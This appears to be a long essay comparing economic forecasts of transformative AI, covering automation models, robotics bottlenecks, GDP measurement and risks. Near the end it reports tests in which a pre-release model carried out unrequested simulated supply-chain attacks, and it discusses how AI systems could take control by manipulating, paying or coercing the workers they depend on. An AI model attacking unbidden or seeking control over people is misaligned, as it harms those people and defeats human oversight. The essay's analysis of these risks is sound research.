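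Daron Acemoglu used this method in 2024 and estimated that AI would raise TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 points, as Jones and Tonetti report. Over ten years, the first estimate implies a productivity gain of less than 1 percent and the second a gain of about 7 percent. The estimates differ because of their inputs, not because of different views about robots. Both predate the coding agents of the past two years, so they are more useful as benchmarks than as current forecasts.

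Korinek and his co-authors built a fuller model of the years from 2026 to 2030, with σ at 0.5. In it, AI automates only cognitive work. They did not allow for rapid progress in robotics, and largely for that reason they stopped at 2030. They set out three scenarios and attached no probabilities to them:

| Scenario | Share of cognitive work AI does by 2030 | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
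| Modest | 6% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 19% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 48% | 32% higher, and growing by 15% a year |

In August 2026, the researchers also asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. With the median answers as inputs, the model produced results close to the substantial scenario.

The extreme scenario is hard to reconcile with Jones and Tonetti's estimate that unlimited productivity in all cognitive tasks would raise GDP by only 18 percent, especially since Charles Jones co-authored both papers. The results differ partly because the newer model sets σ at 0.5 instead of 0.3 and lets displaced workers find other jobs. The most important reason is that Jones and Tonetti hold everything else fixed, including capital, while in the newer model the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price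 of capital.

A forecast without robots therefore still assumes a great deal of physical work. In the extreme scenario, capital's share of income rises from 40 to 55 percent of a GDP that is 32 percent larger, so capital income rises by about 82 percent. Given how responsive the model assumes capital to be, this requires a capital stock about 56 percent larger than without AI. The stock starts at 3.5 times yearly GDP, so the addition is worth about two years of GDP. Nearly all of it would have to be added in less than four years, on top of ordinary investment. If the capital stock couldn't grow at all, GDP in the model would rise by only about 5 percent, even with full employment.

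Korinek and colleagues defend their assumption by noting that the capital would be mostly computing equipment, which investors finance in a world market and companies can build in a year or two. That is reasonable for one data center but much harder to believe for additions on this scale, because people still have to build the chip factories, power plants and buildings. Their 15 percent is therefore closer to a forecast of what cognitive automation could do if construction kept up than of what it would do with today's builders.

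The occupations they classify as "cognitive" employ 62 percent of American workers and include nurses, surgeons and schoolteachers. In the extreme scenario, AI affects about 80 percent of the tasks in these occupations, presumably including some that have to be done at a bedside or in a classroom.

Faster research contributes little in any of the scenarios. Even in the extreme scenario, it makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030, partly because physical tasks hold research back. The researchers say their estimates of innovation effects are probably a lower bound, since the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

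### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Jones and Tonetti run their simulations much further into the future and include every kind of task. They rank tasks by how well machines do them relative to people. New ideas make machines cheap enough to take over more tasks, which raises output. Because the economy spends a fixed share of its output on producing ideas, higher output pays for more research, which leads to more automation.

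This loop slows because ideas get harder to find and because, with σ at 0.3, the tasks that people still do hold back the total. People improve at those tasks by only 0.5 percent a year.

The simulations differ mainly in how fast machines improve. In the simulation that continues historical automation trends, machines initially improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only about 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

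Jones and Tonetti trace the difference to one number, Φ, which measures how strongly the loop feeds itself. It is roughly:

Φ ≈ (p + x/(1−σ)) / g

Here p is the rate at which people improve, x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth of total output. With p at 0.5 percent, x at 1.7 percent and g at 3 percent, Φ is about 1, or 0.95 by a more exact calculation. At the computer industry's pace, x is 4 percent and Φ is about 2. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at:

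Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1 percent a year. At 0.95, the formula gives 19 percent a year. So even the slow simulation is heading for growth close to the explosive range, but it takes so long to get there that nobody now alive would notice much. The destination is also extremely sensitive. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent, and a value slightly above 1 would mean an explosion. These differences say little about the next few decades, for which x and σ matter more.

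Neither simulation describes automation of cognitive work alone. The model doesn't separate physical tasks from cognitive ones, and its single stock of ideas improves machines equally at both. In the slow simulation, AI's lead over robots is no larger than machines' current strengths and weaknesses imply. In the fast one, machines for wiring houses and lifting patients improve as quickly as computers have. Jones and Tonetti expect the real path to mix features of both simulations. But the mixture that matters for this dispute is fast progress in AI for desk work with slow progress in robots, which their model can't produce because it would need two rates of progress.

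The dates in the fast simulation also need adjusting, because it begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, which did not happen. If the same acceleration started in 2026, growth would near 10 percent around 2046 and explode before about 2066.

The forecasts have changed as Jones and Tonetti revised the paper. The January 2026 version put output 19 percent above trend by 2060. In May, after the March paper, Jones showed a newer run called "Moore's Law Everywhere". Bayesian Investor reports that growth in that run reaches 13 percent by 2040, instead of just under 10 percent. The run that continues past trends barely changed. Conversable Economist reports that Jones's summer 2026 article has GDP rising 19 percent if AI replaces cognitive labor that accounts for half of all inputs. The formula for the cap gives that figure when σ is 0.2. These changes make the general shape of the slow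 path more trustworthy than any date on the fast path.

### Epoch AI's GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) handles physical work differently, by expressing every obstacle to automation as an amount of computing power. The model calculates "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms, from investment in chips, hardware research and software research. The amount used to train AI systems determines what share of tasks they can do, and the amount available to run them determines how many digital workers do each task.

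AI therefore automates tasks in order of the training compute they need. Suppose rewiring a house needs a thousand times as much training compute as bookkeeping, and effective compute for training grows tenfold a year. In a model of this kind, AI could rewire houses three years after it could do bookkeeping, without anyone first having to invent a better robotic hand or build a million robots. Epoch AI acknowledges that the framework doesn't capture how the difficulty of automating a task depends on whether it is manual or cognitive.

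The closest users of the model can get to simulating a long robotics lag is to raise the amount of compute that full automation requires. But more investment in chips would still shorten that lag, even if the real obstacle were fragile motors or worn-out joints. The model does include some physical limits elsewhere. Expanding the stock of chips or other capital too quickly raises its cost, and users can include land or natural resources that investment cannot increase.

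GATE can assume either that all displaced workers move smoothly to tasks AI can't do yet or that they leave the workforce permanently. The real outcome would fall between these extremes. The choice of assumption matters most while many physical tasks still need people.

GATE is a simulator, so its growth rates depend on the settings. Korinek and colleagues group it with studies of AGI-driven acceleration, where growth is well above that in their "substantial" scenario. Investment in GATE follows an ideal planner's choices, with perfect foresight unless the user adds uncertainty. Data centers therefore probably get built sooner than real companies would build them, which pushes growth up. Two other simplifications push growth down. GATE leaves out all technological progress unrelated to AI, and it keeps the list of tasks fixed, while a real economy would invent new ones.

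### Forecasts with early robots

Bayesian Investor's reply to Jones states the fast view most clearly. It forecasts capable general-purpose robots around 2030 and therefore growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario. It argues that Jones's slow path implies such robots arrive in the 2040s or later, and that this difference explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth.

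The post argues that robot software already learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more data and computing, and that the remaining work is fairly ordinary hardware engineering. It also argues that robots only have to do the work that expands production, because growth can continue without automating dementia care or professional sports. Once robots can do that work, growth would be limited by things like energy.

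The argument for the narrower requirement is good and fits the earlier evidence that mining, building and assembly matter most for rapid doubling. The claim about hardware is weaker because "ordinary" engineering can take many years.

Bayesian Investor also claims that putting its assumptions into Jones's model should reproduce its forecast. A rough calculation only partly supports this. Suppose machines can do every task from 2030, capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and the economy keeps investing 20 percent of its output, as in the March paper. If new ideas improve machines as much as they have in private business generally, growth reaches 15 to 20 percent by 2040. If new ideas improve them as much as they have improved computers, growth passes 30 percent by about 2035. The early arrival of robots therefore explains most of the gap between this forecast and Jones's slow path, but growth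 of 30 percent also requires machines to improve unusually fast or the economy to invest much more than it does now.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, presents a timeline of imagined events instead of solving an economic model. AI automates AI research and then directs a rapid build-up of robots and factories, so physical work holds the economy back only briefly. Korinek and colleagues use *AI 2027* as one of the benchmarks for their extreme scenario, but the comparison is loose because their scenario has no such robots.

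Growth can also be forecast from investment. Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter assume that technology firms will keep building data centers until one more would bring no profit, and ask how productive AI must become to justify that spending. They conclude that GDP in 2030 would be 5 to 58 percentage points higher, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. Spread over four years, that is roughly 1 to 12 percent of extra growth a year. The estimate reflects investors' beliefs about robots, but readers can't tell from it what those beliefs are, and investors have been badly wrong before.

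### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | What AI automates, and when | Physical work | σ | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | A small share of tasks within ten years | No robot boom | Not needed | Under 0.1 points a year added to TFP growth |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | The same approach with different inputs | No robot boom | Not needed | 0.7 points a year added |
| Korinek and colleagues, 2026 | 6 to 48% of cognitive work by 2030 | People do it, but capital expands quickly | 0.5 | GDP 1.6 to 32% higher in 2030 |
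| Jones and Tonetti, past pace, 2026 | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year at first | Automated along with other tasks | 0.3 | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace, 2026 | 4% of remaining tasks a year at first | Machines for it improve like computers | 0.3 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| GATE, 2025 | Tasks in order of the compute they need | Automated once there is enough compute | Chosen by the user | Depends on the settings |
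| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | All software research and 5% of other sectors | Mostly left to people at first | Varies | Infinite output within six years |
| Bayesian Investor, 2026 | All tasks needed for growth by about 2030 | Capable robots around 2030 | Stops mattering | At least 30% a year by 2040 |
| Wachter and Wachter, 2026 | Whatever would justify AI investment | Not specified | Not specified | GDP 5 to 58 points higher in 2030 |

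Assumptions about robots explain little of the spread in growth forecasts for the years up to 2030. Korinek and colleagues get anything from a barely visible effect to 15 percent growth without changing their treatment of robotics. Their results vary with how much office work AI does, how much it saves and how quickly builders can supply the equipment.

By 2040, it matters much more when capable robots arrive. Growth is still only a little above 2 percent on Jones and Tonetti's slow path, compared with at least 30 percent in Bayesian Investor's forecast. Coey attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to weak links, and most of the weak links that would remain by then are physical. Davidson and colleagues' simulation is the main exception, because its explosion starts in software research.

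### What would tell them apart

GDP figures from before 2028 won't help much in telling the scenarios apart, because in Korinek and colleagues' model almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. By 2030, the difference between 15 percent growth and 2 percent growth would be obvious.

Relative pay could provide evidence sooner. In the extreme scenario, workers outside the cognitive occupations earn 34 percent more in 2030 than they would have without AI, while cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less. Noncognitive workers' pay therefore rises by about half relative to cognitive workers' pay. If AI were taking over a large share of office work and this gap did not open, robots or easy substitution would probably be relieving the physical bottleneck. A gap that stayed small because AI was doing little office work would instead support the cautious forecasts. Economists would have to track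 electricians and roofers separately, because nurses and surgeons are in the cognitive group.

Repeating Jones and Tonetti's measurement of automation would help less. People did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. After five years, they would do about 17.4 percent if automation continued at its historical pace, and about 15.5 percent if it matched the computer industry's pace. ChatGPT's estimates are probably too noisy to distinguish the two, which differ by about two percentage points.

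The pace of construction would be the most direct test of the extreme scenario. If demand for AI is enormous but data centers and power plants open late because there are too few electricians, growth should fall well short of 15 percent even with capable AI. If the capital stock grows rapidly, that would show that human builders are less of a constraint than the bottleneck argument implies.

The test of Bayesian Investor's forecast is whether companies buy general-purpose robots for ordinary production and then order more. Few humanoids do such work today. If robots are to match a typical worker around 2030, some should be doing varied paid work by 2028 or 2029, in buildings that weren't redesigned for them and at a lower cost than a person. Rewiring a renovated house would be a good trial because Jones and Tonetti list it among the jobs they expect humans to keep.

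## Transformation without fast growth in GDP

The definition of transformative AI covers consequences in general, and some very large ones might barely show up in GDP, the measure most growth forecasts use to assess AI. Even if a shortage of builders and nurses held growth to 2 or 3 percent a year, AI could greatly improve people's lives, make catastrophes more likely, or take over decisions that people now make.

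### What real GDP leaves out

Real GDP growth, like productivity growth, is an average of growth rates across products, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose AI does all cognitive work, so cognitive products grow by 50 percent a year while physical ones grow by 1 percent. If cognitive products make up a third of spending, GDP grows by about 17 percent. If they become so cheap that their share falls to 2 percent, GDP growth drops to 2 percent, although people still get 50 percent more software, films and advice every year.

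That low figure may be accurate, because prices roughly reflect how much people value one more unit of something. Someone who already has more films than they could watch in a lifetime gains almost nothing from another thousand.

New goods cause a deeper problem. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. As people come to have enough food, they spend a larger share of their money on music, so GDP growth falls from 5 percent toward 1 percent. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music too, yet real GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented the quartet.

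On a podcast from Epoch AI, Trammell gives a simpler example, an economy whose only good is horses. Its real GDP doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, so with enough horses it would exceed modern America's. But many people would prefer a modern middle-class life to any number of horses.

Trammell accepts that countries with higher GDP are nearly always better places to live, and that living standards and GDP have risen together over the long run. He denies only that the better of two possible futures must be the one with faster growth. His examples prove that the better future can have slower growth, but not that it usually does. He suggests two reasons why it might: inventing more kinds of goods leaves fewer researchers working on each, and makers of new goods gain experience slowly at first because they produce few of them.

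He applies this mainly to a world in which robots can do everything. Even there, he gives roughly a one in four chance that GDP growth never rises above ten times its present rate. He also sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently holds GDP back before growth gets that high. Together these make the odds of reaching that rate about even, though he admits the numbers are imprecise. His argument may apply even more strongly if only cognitive work is automated. AI could then quickly invent new treatments that nurses still had to deliver by hand, so spending would shift toward new goods whose supply grew slowly.

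Health is the most plausible example of a large benefit that GDP would miss, and Conversable Economist suggests it could matter more than AI's effect on growth. Suppose AI designs a pill that costs $100 a year and lowers everyone's yearly risk of death by one in a thousand. Jones uses $10 million as the value of a statistical life, a figure economists derive from what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in risk. At that value, the pill is worth $10,000 a year to each person, more than a tenth of American GDP per person. GDP would record only the $100 and any extra work that healthier people did.

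### Using the value of life instead

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose measuring living standards with the value of a statistical life. This value equals lifetime utility, the benefit people expect from the rest of their lives, divided by the benefit of one more dollar. Because an extra dollar means less to people as they get richer, the formula needs a correction:

growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + ρ − i

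Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and i is the interest rate. The measure should reflect new medicines, cleaner air and greater freedom without anyone having to put a price on each.

In slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones estimate that the value of a statistical life in the United States grew by 6.0 percent a year between 1940 and 2024. With ρ at 1 percent and i at 4.7 percent, this implies that lifetime utility grew by 2.3 percent a year, or sevenfold over the period. The usual calculation from consumption gives only about a doubling.

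The same formula gives −0.5 percent a year for 1980 to 2024. This implies that Americans' lifetime utility fell by about a fifth over the decades that brought them personal computers and the internet, which is hard to believe. The result is also extremely sensitive to the interest rate: with a rate 4 percentage points above that on short-term government debt, the formula would show a loss of more than half since 1940 instead of a gain. The idea is good, but economists couldn't yet use it to tell whether AI had transformed people's lives.

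### Smaller gaps in the figures

Other omissions from GDP are easier to correct. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, adds free content, including AI, to GDP by treating it as one side of a barter with the public. This raises growth by 0.22 percentage points a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with 0.09 points from 1995 to 2022.

Much larger adjustments are possible for AI itself. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) quotes an estimate by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that American AI production, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. The AI sector contributed only about $250 billion to GDP in 2025. Like the growth in transistors per chip, the 2,000 percent figure measures growth in output, and the gains to users may be far smaller.

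Official figures also understated growth long before computers. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* describes a study that found Americans' consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990 after adjusting for quality, instead of 10.3-fold, or 4.2 percent a year instead of 2.6 percent. Adding AI's unrecorded benefits to future growth without making the same adjustment to past growth would therefore make AI look more exceptional than it is.

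A newer gap comes from bookkeeping rather than from how people value goods. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) finds that official figures understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year because they miss most of what Nvidia earns by designing chips. In its example, Nvidia pays a foreign factory $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data center then buys the finished product for $50,000.

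Statisticians add the data center's $50,000 of spending to GDP and subtract $50,000 of imports, leaving zero. They should also add $30,000 of exports for Nvidia's contribution, but customs officials don't record that export because the chip wasn't shipped from the United States. Taiwan's statisticians leave out Nvidia's contribution too, so it is missing from measured world output.

If Nvidia's profits kept growing at their recent pace, the gap would reach almost 2 percentage points a year by the end of 2028. An error that large could hide an acceleration in growth from anyone using GDP to test the forecasts. Economists can check for it because the income appears in gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes instead of spending. But even 2 points would be a small part of the 20 to 30 percent that counts as explosive growth.

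Correcting GDP for chips or free content doesn't change what "transformative" means. Replacing GDP with lifetime utility doesn't either, if "transformative" means having consequences comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, but it does change the claim about growth. An economy that cured most diseases while growing at 2 percent would be transformed, and Kording and Marinescu would still be right that physical work had kept its output from growing explosively. The claim of transformation also risks becoming impossible to refute, so its defenders need to name in advance what should change if GDP doesn't, such as death rates.

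### One broken link

Weak links delay the benefits of AI because an economy needs nearly all of its essential tasks to improve. Jones argues that they could also bring harm sooner, since an attacker has to damage only one. The CES function from the restaurant example shows the asymmetry. Suppose output depends on twenty equally important tasks, σ is 0.5, and one task changes while the other nineteen stay the same:

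| Change in one task | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| Becomes unlimited | +5% |
| Doubles | +3% |
| Falls by half | −5% |
| Falls by 90 percent | −31% |
| Falls by 99 percent | −83% |

In an interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), Jones gives hacking the electricity grid and wiping out the balances at a large bank as examples of harm. He expects AI's effects on the labor market to take 30 or 40 years, and had found that reassuring because it leaves time to adapt. He became more worried than he was a year earlier when he realised that the same reasoning doesn't apply to these harms.

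An attack over a computer network needs almost no physical labor, so slow progress in robotics wouldn't delay it. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that AI was improving on the institute's cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend implied. In September 2026, the institute reported tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without the company's cyber safeguards. The model completed an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These findings about capability are serious, but simulations can't show how much damage a real attack would do.

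The table also overstates lasting harm because it leaves out repairs to the damaged task and ways around it. Banks keep backups, for example, and defenders can use AI as well. If a country lost all its output for a week and then recovered fully, it would lose about 2 percent of a year's output.

Attackers face weak links too. Jones also worries about someone using AI to design a deadly virus, but he accepts that this might require a laboratory. In the trial with laboratory novices, AI models from mid-2025 didn't clearly help participants complete the core sequence of tasks. The asymmetry Jones describes is therefore strongest for attacks that someone can carry out entirely by computer.

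AI could also shift power without destroying anything. Governments already have access to cameras and phone records, but the number of people available to watch, listen and read often limits surveillance. Persuasion requires little physical equipment beyond a screen. Military planning depends more on physical things, since a plan is useless without soldiers and weapons, but a better plan could still decide a war between two similar armies. In all three cases one side gains at another's expense, so the balance of power could change a great deal while world output barely changed. Nuclear weapons similarly had large effects on international politics without making any country's economy grow explosively.

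Most of these harms would have much smaller consequences than the Industrial Revolution. A bank failure or a week without electricity wouldn't count as transformation, but an engineered pandemic or a permanent change in who holds power might. Counting such events is consistent with defining transformative AI by its consequences, but it doesn't address whether AI would make the world rich.

AI's risks to life may still matter more than growth does. Jones calculates that someone who values their life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person, or about 5 percent of GDP a year if spread over two decades. Jones notes that the calculation ignores whether the spending would reduce the risk.

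### Can AI take control while people run the power stations?

An AI system that needs people to run power plants and chip factories might seem unable to take control from them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has proposed a test of when that dependence would end. She calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if they "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human dropped dead. She counts the machines as part of this population, which would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, make chips and build more robots, and eventually find new materials and sources of energy.

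Cotra's test is much stricter than most definitions of AGI, and it depends both on what companies have built and on what AI can do. If AI could run power plants but people still ran all of them, the AI population wouldn't be self-sufficient. She chose this milestone because an AI system that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 percent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

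Lee points to delivery robots, which he saw working well on the pavements of a university campus six years ago. He expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. He also argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a capable enough system could learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is plausible for chip factories, where the profits would be large, but weaker for the thousands of less profitable suppliers they depend on.

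Self-sufficiency matters less for an AI takeover than for human extinction. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks, because they could manipulate or coerce people into doing the work. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society by telling people with cameras and earpieces what to do, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he doubts people would put up with it.

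History gives some support to Cotra's side, since rulers have always depended on the labor of people who could have overthrown them by acting together. A single worker who refuses is easy to replace. An AI system that controlled money could pay wages, and the workers might not know who employed them. But money is useful only while other people accept it, and coercion would require human guards until robots could do their job. Dependence therefore gives people power only if they realise what is happening and can organise. A strike at power plants could shut down data centers within days, while a strike at chip factories might take years to have much effect, because existing chips would keep working.

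The objection about the meaning of "transformative" is weakest here. If AI systems made the important decisions and people carried them out, the consequences would be at least comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution, even if output grew at 2 percent a year.

How easily this could happen depends partly on how many people the AI systems would need. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, but she can imagine a future in which millions of robots need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks the number would stay far higher because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world. For example, if a machine at a mine in Chile can do 99 percent of the work, someone still has to be there to do the other 1 percent.

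Cotra would like researchers to map every step of AI production and track how many people it needs. Tens of millions of workers would be hard to coerce in secret, but a few thousand would be much easier to pay or threaten. A few thousand willing defectors could also be enough even if everyone else refused.
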